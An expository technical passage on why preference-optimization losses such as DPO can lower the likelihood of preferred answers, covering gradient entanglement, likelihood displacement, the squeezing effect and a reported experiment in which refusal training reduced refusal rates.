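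*AMaPO* states that its baselines were thoroughly tuned, but its Mistral scores for DPO and SimPO exactly match those that Meng and colleagues published in 2024. This suggests that the paper reused the older results. If so, differences in software or the amount of tuning could account for part of the gain.

Its own ablations raise a further doubt. Removing the rule that sets some margins to zero lowered the length-controlled win rate of the Llama 3 Base model from 26.3% to 22.3%, but raised that of the Instruct model from 46.1% to 48.6%. The score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, rose by only 0.1 points for the Base model and fell for the Instruct model. The cleanest evidence that using the size of a score difference can help comes from ODPO's comparisons with DPO across a shared range of $\beta$, but these used small models on narrow tasks.

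## Why do both likelihoods often move together?

The DPO gradient pushes the chosen trajectory's log-likelihood up, yet in the worked pair with $\beta = 0.1$ that log-likelihood fell by 5. This can happen because the model uses the same parameters for both trajectories, so a step that makes the rejected one less likely can also make the chosen one less likely. Yuan and colleagues named this coupling gradient entanglement and derived the conditions under which both likelihoods fall, both rise, or move in opposite directions.

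### One step of DPO

Let $g_c$ and $g_r$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-likelihoods. Each is a list with one number per parameter, showing how fast the log-likelihood rises as that parameter increases. One step of gradient descent on a single pair, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta = C\,(g_c - g_r), \qquad C = \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-z)$$

For a small step, the change in a log-likelihood is approximately the inner product of its gradient with $\Delta\theta$. (An inner product multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results.) This is a first-order approximation, which treats the log-likelihood as a straight line over the length of the step. It gives

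$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) \approx C\left(\|g_c\|^2 - g_c \cdot g_r\right)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \approx C\left(g_c \cdot g_r - \|g_r\|^2\right)$$

The squared norm $\|g_c\|^2$ measures how strongly a step along $g_c$ raises the chosen trajectory's log-likelihood. The inner product $g_c \cdot g_r$ measures the overlap between the two trajectories, and it is positive if parameter changes that raise one log-likelihood tend to raise the other. With no overlap, the chosen log-likelihood would always rise and the rejected one would always fall.

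Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the likelihood gap, $C\,\|g_c - g_r\|^2$, which is never negative. A small enough step therefore always widens the gap, but the overlap decides how:

- If $g_c \cdot g_r$ is smaller than both squared norms, the chosen trajectory rises and the rejected one falls.
- If $g_c \cdot g_r$ lies above $\|g_c\|^2$ but below $\|g_r\|^2$, both fall, and the rejected one falls further.
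- If $g_c \cdot g_r$ lies above $\|g_r\|^2$ but below $\|g_c\|^2$, both rise, and the chosen one rises further.

Suppose the squared norms are 4 for the chosen trajectory and 9 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 5. The log-likelihoods then change in proportion to 4 − 5 = −1 and 5 − 9 = −4. The gap widens by 3 although both trajectories have become less likely. Other values give other results:

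| $\lVert g_c\rVert^2$ | $\lVert g_r\rVert^2$ | $g_c \cdot g_r$ | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | −2 | +6 | −11 | +17 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 | +7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| 9 | 9 | 8 | +1 | −1 | +2 |

The last row has the largest overlap, but the two trajectories still move apart. An inner product cannot exceed the product of the two norms, so when the norms are equal it cannot exceed either squared norm. For both likelihoods to fall, the rejected gradient must therefore be larger than the chosen one, and the overlap must be high. The chosen trajectory's likelihood falls when the cosine similarity, the inner product divided by both norms, exceeds $\|g_c\|/\|g_r\|$. In the first example it falls because the similarity is 5/6, or about 0.83, and the ratio of the norms is only 2/3.

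### How other losses shift the balance

DPO pushes on both log-likelihoods with equal strength, but many losses do not. Let $d_c$ be the rate at which a loss falls as the chosen log-likelihood rises, and $d_r$ the rate at which it falls as the rejected one drops. The same expansion then gives

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) \approx \eta\left(d_c\,\|g_c\|^2 - d_r\; g_c \cdot g_r\right)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x) \approx \eta\left(d_c\; g_c \cdot g_r - d_r\,\|g_r\|^2\right)$$

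If the overlap and both rates are positive, the chosen trajectory does not fall and the rejected one does not rise as long as

$$\frac{g_c \cdot g_r}{\|g_c\|^2} \;\le\; \frac{d_c}{d_r} \;\le\; \frac{\|g_r\|^2}{g_c \cdot g_r}$$

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, which treats training as a continuous flow, calls this condition the disentanglement band. Both likelihoods fall when the ratio is below the band and rise when it is above. With squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the band runs from 1.25 to 1.8. DPO's ratio is always 1, so both likelihoods fall for this pair.

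An anchor term raises $d_c$ and leaves $d_r$ unchanged. At the start of DPO training with $\beta = 0.1$, both rates are 0.05. Adding the chosen log-likelihood with a weight of 0.02 raises $d_c$ to 0.07 and the ratio to 1.4, which is inside the band. A weight of 1 raises the ratio to 21. Both trajectories then become more likely, but the rejected one gains more, so the gap narrows. Training with such a strong anchor is close to SFT, which can also raise both likelihoods, as Hong and colleagues found with OPT-350M.

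The right anchor weight also changes during training, because DPO's push weakens as the gap grows but the anchor's does not, so the ratio rises. When $\sigma(-z)$ has fallen to 0.1, an anchor weight of 0.02 gives a ratio of 3, which would be above the band if the gradients had stayed the same.

Length normalization makes the ratio equal to the rejected trajectory's length divided by the chosen one's. If the rejected trajectory has 75 tokens and the chosen one has 50, the ratio is 1.5 and their likelihoods move apart. If the lengths are swapped, the ratio is 0.67 and the chosen trajectory's likelihood falls faster than under DPO. Yuan and colleagues expect normalization to help when the lengths differ a lot and the longer trajectory has a much larger gradient. When the lengths are equal, the condition is the same as in DPO.

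SPPO's squared losses give a ratio slightly above 1. With log-likelihoods of −45 and −60 and $1/\beta = 1{,}000$, the ratio is (1,000 + 45)/(1,000 − 60), or 1.11. This favours the chosen trajectory but would not be enough for the pair above.

Some losses correct the ratio during training. One, DIL-BCE, sets $d_c$ to the logistic function of minus the chosen log-ratio and $d_r$ to the logistic function of the rejected log-ratio. Both start at 0.5, so the ratio is 1 and both likelihoods in the pair above begin to fall, as they do under DPO. Once the log-ratios reach −0.1 and −0.4, the ratio is 1.31 and the likelihood of the chosen trajectory stops falling, if the gradients have not changed. In a comparison on Mistral 7B, *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* found that DIL-BCE avoided the decline in both likelihoods that DPO showed, although both losses widened the gap between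 them.

### What shared tokens do

Two answers to the same prompt usually have many words in common. To see how this affects the overlap between the answers' gradients, Yuan and colleagues analysed simplified models in which they could calculate them exactly.

Suppose that each answer is a single token, that training changes only the model's last layer, and that the model spreads its probability evenly over $M$ tokens. If $h$ is the model's internal representation of the prompt, the gradients of the two answers' log-likelihoods have inner product $-\|h\|^2/M$, and each has squared norm $\|h\|^2(M-1)/M$. The inner product is negative because the probabilities of all tokens at a position sum to one, so raising the probability of "Positive" lowers that of "Negative", and the two likelihoods move apart.

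The result is different if the answers differ at one token in the middle and then continue with the same words. Here Yuan and colleagues assume that each position has one set of adjustable scores, which an update moves for both answers at once. They also assume that the model gives each later shared word at least as much probability after the chosen token as after the rejected one, and gives every alternative to that word no more. These assumptions about probabilities come from the paper that introduced DPO-Positive, a variant of DPO with an anchor term. One DPO step then has three effects on the chosen answer:

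- The log-likelihoods of the words before the difference stay the same, because the two pushes cancel exactly.
- The log-likelihood of the differing token rises in proportion to $1 - p_c + p_r$, where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens at that position.
- The log-likelihoods of the shared words after the difference fall or, at best, stay the same.

Suppose the model gives the chosen token a probability of 0.5 and the rejected token 0.3. The chosen token's log-likelihood rises by 0.8 units. Suppose also that a later token, shared by both answers, has a probability of 0.9 in the chosen answer and 0.6 in the rejected one, with a single alternative taking the remaining probability in each case. For this shared token, the squared gradient norms are 0.02 in the chosen answer and 0.32 in the rejected one, and the inner product is 0.08. Its log-likelihood in the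 chosen answer therefore changes by 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06. Fourteen such tokens lower the chosen answer's log-likelihood by 0.84, which is more than the 0.8 gained at the differing token, so the whole chosen answer becomes less likely.

The gradients are unequal here because the model is more certain of the shared word after the correct token. A word with a probability near 1 has little room to rise, so its gradient is small. The model is less certain of the same word in the rejected answer, so the gradient there is larger, and the push to lower the word's probability is stronger than the push to raise it.

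A shared opening does less harm, but it can still do some, because in a real model the update at the differing token also changes parameters that earlier positions use. In the last-layer model, Yuan and colleagues show that a long shared opening can make the two likelihoods rise or fall together. *Unintentional Unalignment* relates the fall in the chosen trajectory's likelihood to the similarity of the two answers' internal representations.

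The rejected gradient may also be larger because unlikely trajectories can have much larger gradients than likely ones. A language model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. With respect to these scores, the gradient norm of one token's log-likelihood rises from almost 0 when the token is nearly certain to at most 1.41 when it is nearly impossible. *InfoPO* (2025) also gives this reason but overstates the growth, arguing that the gradient becomes extremely large as the rejected trajectory's probability approaches zero. The gradient of a log-likelihood is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, and the gradient of the probability shrinks as well.

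### The sentiment experiment

Yuan and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 small, an old and very small language model. The prompts were tweets, the chosen answer gave the correct sentiment, and the rejected answer gave the opposite one. They fine-tuned the model first and then trained it with DPO, using four answer formats:

| Format | Chosen answer to a positive tweet | Chosen log-likelihood |
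|---|---|---|
| Single token | "Positive." | Rose |
| Short suffix | "Positive sentiment." | Fell |
| Long suffix | "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." | Fell further |
| Prefix and suffix | "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement." | Did not rise |

The cosine similarity between the two gradients followed the same order. For single-token answers it soon became negative and stayed negative, while for the suffix formats it was positive and increased with suffix length. Yuan and colleagues also compared the gradients token by token for one pair in the last format. The similarity was below zero between the gradients for "positive" and "negative", and close to 1 for some of the identical words.

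But in the suffix formats the measured overlap never exceeded the chosen gradient's squared norm. The chosen log-likelihood should therefore have risen under the first-order condition, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation may be too loose. The mismatch may also have arisen because the condition describes a step on one pair, while real training combines many pairs in each step. The answers in this dataset are almost identical from one tweet to the next, so updates for other pairs could easily have affected the shared words. The experiment supports the link between shared tokens and falling likelihoods but does not confirm the exact threshold.

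### Larger models and other tasks

For the summarization runs, Yuan and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for one pass through the Reddit comparisons, without fine-tuning them on summaries first. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and measured the log-likelihoods on held-out pairs.

The log-likelihoods of both the chosen and rejected trajectories tended to fall under DPO and under R-DPO, which adds a length penalty. SimPO and IPO lowered the average log-likelihood per token of both trajectories. (The IPO implementation used in these experiments also divides by length, unlike the loss in the original IPO paper.) SPPO made the chosen trajectories more likely and the rejected ones less likely. The chosen log-likelihood also rose under all four losses with an anchor: RRHF, SLiC-HF, DPO-Positive,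 and CPO, which drops DPO's reference model and adds an anchor term.

These directions agree with the conditions, but some are stronger evidence than others. An anchor term directly rewards a higher chosen log-likelihood, so a rise is expected even without a theory of entanglement. The fall in both likelihoods under DPO is stronger evidence. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows the same pattern for Pythia-410M, a much smaller model, on the HH-RLHF dialogues. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) combines length-normalized DPO with an anchor, and its chosen trajectories mostly kept their likelihood. The study had no run without the anchor, so it cannot show that the anchor was responsible.

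Mathematical reasoning seems especially prone to the problem, since a correct and an incorrect solution may share most of their calculations. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi et al., 2025) compared the gradients of good and bad trajectories on three datasets. The updates from the two kinds of trajectory opposed each other much more on MATH, a set of competition problems, than on HH-RLHF or film reviews. The incorrect solutions in MATH also had consistently larger gradient norms than the correct ones. These are the two conditions for both likelihoods to fall, and the probabilities of correct and incorrect solutions did fall together during training.

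In those runs, Oh and colleagues used a loss with a separate term for each trajectory, rather than a margin-based loss. Each term raises the length-normalized probability of a correct solution or lowers that of an incorrect one. Entanglement comes from the shared parameters, so it affects any loss that pushes one trajectory up and another down, although Yuan and colleagues describe it as inherent in margin-based losses. DPO and other losses that depend only on the plain log-likelihood gap are more susceptible because they fix the two pushes at equal strength, whatever the gradients are.

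Oh and colleagues also tested whether training works better when it pushes down the probability of incorrect solutions less strongly. They estimated each trajectory's future probability by extrapolating the model's changes during training, and weighted the trajectory by that estimate. An incorrect solution therefore loses weight before its probability has fallen far. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% on Qwen3-4B-Base, but only from 29.7% to 30.9% on Llama 3.2 3B. Most of the gain came from the lower weight on incorrect solutions, as expected from the entanglement account.

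### Two proposals from the theory

Yuan and colleagues end with two ideas for new methods, which they propose but do not test. One is to divide each gradient by its own norm before subtracting:

$$\Delta\theta = C\left(\frac{g_c}{\|g_c\|} - \frac{g_r}{\|g_r\|}\right)$$

This makes $d_c/d_r$ equal to $\|g_r\|/\|g_c\|$, which always lies inside the band. For the pair with squared norms of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the ratio is 1.5. The chosen log-likelihood changes in proportion to 2 − 5/3 = 0.33 and the rejected one in proportion to 5/2 − 3 = −0.5. To first order, the chosen log-likelihood can never fall and the rejected one can never rise, but this guarantee covers only a step on a single pair. The method also needs the two gradients of every pair separately, whereas ordinary training computes only their sum. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* later proposed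 and tested a related method, reward calibration, which adjusts the two pushes during training to bring their ratio into the band.

The other proposal is to compare only the important tokens. Each token gets a learned score, and the loss includes the token's log-ratio only if the score exceeds a threshold. A penalty on the number of included tokens keeps the selection small. In the sentiment task, the ideal selection would contain only "positive" and "negative", whose gradients do not entangle. But training could lower the loss by excluding tokens that the model ranks badly instead of learning from them.

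*GAW-PO* (2026) tests a related idea. It takes the inner product of each rejected token's gradient with the gradient of the chosen trajectory in the same pair, and with the average gradient over all chosen trajectories. If either product is high, the method protects the token from the downward push. Replacing the single average gradient with four, one per cluster of similar chosen trajectories, raised the average benchmark score only from 47.82 to 47.94.

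### Why some average fall is unavoidable

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, explain falling likelihoods without using gradients. If the trajectories are samples from the reference model, their average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)$$

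Any change from the reference model's output distribution lowers the average log-likelihood of the reference model's own samples, whatever loss caused the change. This is because the KL divergence between the reference model and the trained model is positive unless the two are identical.

Good answers can become more likely even when the average log-probability falls. In the earlier example, where the probabilities of two answers went from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the average log-ratio is −0.51, although the first answer became more likely. The equation's implications for chosen trajectories depend on where those trajectories came from.

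Suppose both trajectories in every pair are random samples from the reference model. Let $K$ be the KL divergence in the equation and $G$ the average log-ratio gap. The average log-ratios of the chosen and rejected trajectories add to $-2K$ and differ by $G$, so the chosen average is $G/2 - K$ and the rejected average is $-G/2 - K$. With $K = 3$ and $G = 4$, the averages are −1 and −5. With $G = 10$, they are +2 and −8. The chosen trajectories become more likely on average if the gap exceeds twice the divergence. If developers instead keep the best and worst of five samples, the equation applies only to all five together, including the three they discard.

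The equation applies to the chosen trajectories on their own if the reference model reproduces their distribution. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers often fine-tune the reference model only on the chosen trajectories, as *Direct Preference Optimization* recommends. If this fine-tuning were perfect, the chosen trajectories would be samples from the reference model, and their average log-likelihood would have to fall.

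Real fine-tuning is imperfect, which leaves some room for a rise. If $q$ is the distribution that the chosen trajectories come from, their average log-ratio is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\left(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) - \mathrm{KL}\left(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right)$$

The last term cannot be negative, so the average log-likelihood can rise by at most $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, the distance remaining between the reference model and $q$ after fine-tuning. If that distance is zero, the average cannot rise at all. This limit applies to new trajectories from $q$, so a model can still memorize the chosen trajectories in its training set and make them much more likely. If the chosen trajectories come from people or other models and the reference model has not learned to imitate them, the equation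 gives no reason to expect their likelihood to fall.

Rafailov and colleagues compared runs with and without this fine-tuning, using Pythia 2.8B and the Reddit summaries. With fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected summaries both fell while the gap between them grew. Without it, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the implicit reward of chosen summaries stayed above zero. These results fit the KL argument, but Yuan and colleagues also skipped the fine-tuning in their summarization runs, and DPO still lowered the chosen log-likelihood. Because their reference models had not learned to imitate the chosen summaries, the KL argument does not imply that this log-likelihood must fall. Gradient entanglement can explain why it did.

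## Where does the lost probability go, and when is that harmful?

When the chosen and rejected trajectories both become less likely, the lost probability goes to other outputs. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign if the outputs that gain probability are about as good as the chosen trajectory, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse. If a model is trained to answer "Yes, certainly", a shift of probability to "Certainly, yes" is benign, while a shift to "No" is catastrophic.

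The risk depends on how many acceptable answers the task has. A request for travel advice has many, so probability that leaves one may well reach another. Almost any displacement from the correct answer to a mathematics problem moves probability to wrong answers, because few others are correct. Razin and colleagues suggest that this explains the cases where DPO lowers scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks.

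### One prompt and one token

Researchers had previously attributed displacement to long answers, large numbers of training pairs or models with too little capacity. Razin and colleagues removed these complications by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. They took the prompts from Persona, a dataset of statements that a model has to agree or disagree with. They fine-tuned each model on the chosen tokens, ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt, and repeated this ten times with different prompts.

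The table gives the average probability of the chosen token before DPO and at its lowest point during training.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
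| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", variants of "Sure" |

The variants differ only in capitalization or a preceding space, but the model has a separate token for each. The fall from 0.99 to 0.03 is therefore mostly harmless if the model now writes "yes" instead of "Yes". The effect can be catastrophic when the chosen and rejected tokens mean nearly the same thing. For example, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" often sharply raised the probability of "Yes".

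The results were similar without the initial fine-tuning and with IPO in place of DPO. However, displacement does not always occur with one-token answers. In the sentiment experiment by Yuan and colleagues, the chosen answer "Positive." became more likely.

### Why "Yes" can gain from "No" over "Never"

The explanation is in how a language model scores possible next tokens. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. Each token $k$ in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, the output embedding $W_k$, and its score before the softmax is the inner product $W_k \cdot h$.

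Razin and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which training adjusts both kinds of embedding directly. The log-likelihood gap between two tokens is the difference between their scores, $(W_c - W_r) \cdot h$. To widen the gap, training therefore moves $h$ in the direction $W_c - W_r$, which changes the score of every other token too. For any token $k$ other than the chosen and rejected ones, they prove that

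$$\frac{d}{dt}\log \pi_\theta(k \mid x) \;\propto\; W_k \cdot (W_c - W_r) + \text{constant}$$

where $t$ is training time and the constant is the same for all these tokens. The tokens that gain most are those whose output embeddings align best with the difference between the chosen and rejected embeddings.

Suppose there are only three tokens, with output embeddings (−4, 4) for "No", (−6, 2) for "Never" and (6, 2) for "Yes". If the hidden embedding is (0, 1), their scores are 4, 2 and 2. "No" is the chosen token and "Never" the rejected one, so their output embeddings differ by (−4, 4) − (−6, 2) = (2, 2). In the next table, the hidden embedding moves in this direction while the output embeddings stay fixed.

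| Hidden embedding | Scores of "No", "Never", "Yes" | "No" | "Never" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 4, 2, 2 | 78.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| (0.25, 1.25) | 4, 1, 4 | 48.8% | 2.4% | 48.8% |
| (0.5, 1.5) | 4, 0, 6 | 11.9% | 0.2% | 87.9% |

The log-likelihood gap between "No" and "Never" grows from 2 to 4, as the loss requires, but "Yes" ends up with most of the probability. The embeddings of "No" and "Never" both have a strongly negative first coordinate, so subtracting the second from the first removes most of what they share. The remainder, (2, 2), has an inner product of 0 with the embedding of "No" and 16 with that of "Yes". Training has therefore moved the hidden embedding away from "Never" and, in this example, toward "Yes".

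Real training also changes the output embeddings, which on its own raises the chosen token's probability. At the start of the example, with equal learning rates, this adds 0.32 to the rate of change of the log-likelihood of "No", but the change in the hidden embedding contributes −0.85, so the probability of "No" still falls.

The theorem also explains why displacement tends to be worse when the two answers are similar. The larger the inner product $W_c \cdot W_r$, the stronger the downward pressure on the chosen token. But the result covers only the rate of change at a given moment, and a real network cannot adjust the hidden embedding of one prompt without affecting others.

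### A score for finding harmful pairs

Longer answers have a hidden embedding at every token position. Let $H_c$ be the sum of these embeddings over the chosen trajectory and $H_r$ the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) as

$$\mathrm{CHES} = H_c \cdot H_r - \|H_c\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, with summed hidden embeddings in place of gradients. The exact formula for the change in likelihood multiplies each pair of hidden embeddings by a coefficient between −2 and 2. These coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets examined, so the score replaces them all with 1. Computing the score takes one pass of the data through the model and no gradients.

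To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a collection of compared answers to general instructions. They took five subsets of 512 pairs each: the lowest-scoring pairs, those around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the highest-scoring pairs. They trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with DPO on each subset separately and measured how the average log-likelihood of the chosen answers changed.

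For all three models, the order of the subsets by score exactly matched their order by displacement. Training on high-scoring subsets greatly reduced the probability of the chosen answers, while training on low-scoring subsets increased it. The researchers found similar patterns on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, and with IPO.

They repeated the test with two other measures of similarity: edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length, and the inner product of the two answers' final hidden embeddings. Neither measure predicted displacement, and training on almost every subset selected with them made the chosen answers more likely.

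Some of the score's predictive power may come from length. In current models, the hidden embeddings of different answers usually point in broadly similar directions; for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of their inner products were positive. A longer rejected answer therefore adds more positive terms to $H_c \cdot H_r$, and high-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one. The other two measures don't capture this difference in length.

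A second version of the score divides each sum by its number of tokens. If $H_c$ is (4, 2) and $H_r$ is (5, 1), each over two tokens, the original score is 22 − 20 = 2 and the normalized score is 5.5 − 5 = 0.5. If the rejected answer instead has four tokens with the same average embedding, $H_r$ doubles to (10, 2) and the original score rises to 24, but the normalized score stays at 0.5.

### Training to refuse that produced compliance

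Displacement did practical harm in the refusal experiment. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. For each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench, a test of refusal behaviour, the model wrote two answers and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or not. A refusal always ranked above a non-refusal. If both answers were the same type, the ranking model PairRM picked the better one.

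DPO training on these pairs reduced the loss, but it also made both models refuse less often on the training prompts:

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |

Refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Every label favoured refusal whenever the two answers differed in type, and no part of the training rewarded helpful answers to unsafe prompts, so the training did not include the compromise with helpfulness that safety training often involves.

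This happened because both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, since the models already refused most requests. Like the pair that prefers "No" over "Never", these pairs train the model to prefer one refusal over another, and both refusals can lose probability to an answer that complies with the request.

Normalized CHES scores were higher for pairs of the same type (two refusals or two non-refusals) than for mixed pairs. Razin and colleagues also trained the models on only the two-refusal pairs and, separately, on only the two-non-refusal pairs. Refusal rates fell in both cases. Choosing randomly between two answers of the same type, instead of using PairRM, made little difference to the main result.

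They then trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalized scores, which raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. A smaller dataset may change the model less, which could explain a smaller fall but not an increase. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but when they kept more, the refusal rate fell again. Adding an anchor term while training on the full dataset also prevented the fall, though it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled answers from many different models caused no displacement, so DPO could teach refusal when the answers in a pair were different enough.

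Filtering is less clearly useful for general instruction following, where displacement is often benign. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) tested CHES filtering on UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B. Keeping 90% of the pairs gave benchmark scores of 8.13 and 13.91, while keeping 50% gave 6.16 and 11.93, perhaps because many of the discarded pairs contained useful information despite their high CHES scores. Computing CHES took about 50 minutes on eight H100 processors, compared with 20 minutes for a filter based on the DPO loss.

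### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024) argue instead, in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, that pushing down an already unlikely output moves probability mainly to the model's most likely output. They call this the squeezing effect. They tracked many kinds of answers during DPO, including rephrasings of the chosen and rejected ones, and found that none of them became more likely.

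A model with three possible outputs is enough to derive it. Let the outputs have scores $z_k$ and probabilities $p_k$, and let $r$ be the rejected output. Its log-probability is

$$\log p_r = z_r - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The derivative of this with respect to $z_r$ is $1 - p_r$, and with respect to any other score $z_k$ it is $-p_k$. A step of size $\eta$ that lowers $\log p_r$ therefore changes the scores by

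$$\Delta z_r = -\eta\,(1 - p_r), \qquad \Delta z_k = +\eta\, p_k \quad (k \neq r)$$

Every other output's score rises in proportion to its current probability. Probabilities depend only on how the scores compare with one another, so an output gains only if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average. To first order, the change in the log-probability of each other output is

$$\Delta \log p_k \approx \eta\left(p_k + p_r - \sum_j p_j^2\right)$$

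Suppose the model's most likely output has a probability of 0.80, the chosen one 0.15 and the rejected one 0.05. The squared probabilities sum to 0.665, so an output other than the rejected one gains probability only if it starts above 0.665 − 0.05 = 0.615. The most likely output's log-probability rises by 0.185$\eta$, and the chosen output's falls by 0.465$\eta$. The most likely output's probability rises by 0.148$\eta$, of which 0.078$\eta$ comes from the rejected output and 0.070$\eta$ from the chosen one.

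The result changes if the rejected output is likely. If the favourite has probability 0.4, the chosen output 0.1 and the rejected output 0.5, the sum of squares is 0.42 and the threshold is −0.08, so the favourite and the chosen output both gain. The squeezing effect is therefore strongest when the model's distribution is concentrated on one output and the rejected output is improbable. Ren and Sutherland expect this to be common in offline data, because people or other models wrote the answers. Answers sampled from the model itself are usually more probable.

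Later work on reinforcement learning uses the same calculation. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that penalizing a sampled token raises each other token's score in proportion to that other token's own probability. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that this leaves too little probability for valid but less likely lines of reasoning. Both papers use the derivative of the rejected token's probability, which includes an extra factor of $p_r$. This factor does not affect which token gains most, but it shrinks as the rejected token becomes unlikely. DPO uses the derivative of the log-probability, which does not include this factor.

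### What happens when both pushes act together

The calculation so far includes only the downward push on the rejected output, but DPO also pushes the chosen one up. In the three-way example, the upward push changes the scores of the favourite, chosen and rejected outputs by −0.80$\eta$, +0.85$\eta$ and −0.05$\eta$. The downward push changes them by +0.80$\eta$, +0.15$\eta$ and −0.95$\eta$, so the total changes are 0, +$\eta$ and −$\eta$.

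| Output | Probability | Change in log-probability, downward push only | Both pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 0.80 | +0.185$\eta$ | −0.10$\eta$ |
| Chosen | 0.15 | −0.465$\eta$ | +0.90$\eta$ |
| Rejected | 0.05 | −1.565$\eta$ | −1.10$\eta$ |

The squeezing disappears, and the favourite now loses probability. With both pushes, the chosen output's log-probability changes by $\eta(1 - p_c + p_r)$, which is never negative. Razin and colleagues prove this for any number of one-token answers when there is a single training pair and the hidden embedding stays fixed. They conclude that the squeezing effect cannot fully explain displacement, and that a theory of displacement must also describe how the hidden embeddings change.

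This objection is correct for one-token answers, but it does not rule out squeezing in longer ones. The upward and downward pushes cancel only if they act after the same text. Once the chosen and rejected trajectories diverge, each later token of the rejected one gets a downward push with no matching upward push in that context, so squeezing can occur there. This makes the chosen trajectory less likely only if the effect spreads to that trajectory's own contexts, which happens more easily if the hidden embeddings are similar. The two accounts may therefore describe parts of the same process.

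*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a longer treatment of the squeezing account, also uses a simplified model with directly trainable hidden embeddings. The two theories therefore differ less in the mathematics of a single update than in which part of the update is decisive under each theory.

### What the experiments can distinguish

The two accounts make different predictions about which outputs gain and which pairs do the most damage:

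| Question | Embedding account | Squeezing account |
|---|---|---|
| Which outputs gain? | Those aligned with the chosen embedding minus the rejected one | The output that was already most likely |
| Which pairs are worst? | Pairs with similar hidden embeddings | Pairs with a very unlikely rejected answer |
| What would help? | Pairs with more distinct answers | Rejected answers that the model finds more likely |

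The one-token experiments support the embedding account. The chosen token started with an average probability of at least 0.65 in every row of the results, so it was usually the model's most likely token. The squeezing effect alone would have raised its probability further, but its probability fell, and in some runs a token with the opposite meaning became more likely.

The refusal experiment supports the same conclusion, though less decisively. The model being trained generated both answers in each pair, and squeezing should be weaker for such answers. But the pairs stayed fixed during training, so the rejected answers could have become unlikely later.

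Ren and Sutherland found evidence for squeezing in longer answers. They trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two smaller Qwen models, on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, and tracked the probabilities of answers to 500 of the prompts. They also summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen answer. In the reported run, this sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, while the other tracked answers became less likely. The chosen answer's log-probability had risen less during SFT, from −130 to −90.

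This shows that the model gave much more probability to its most likely next token. It does not show that any complete answer became more likely, because each of these tokens was predicted from the preceding text of the chosen answer, not from the earlier top predictions. The tokens may not even form a sensible sentence when joined together. Eight passes is also a long DPO run, and Ren and Sutherland present the effect as a consequence of training for too long. They suggest that it explains why some models repeat phrases after DPO.

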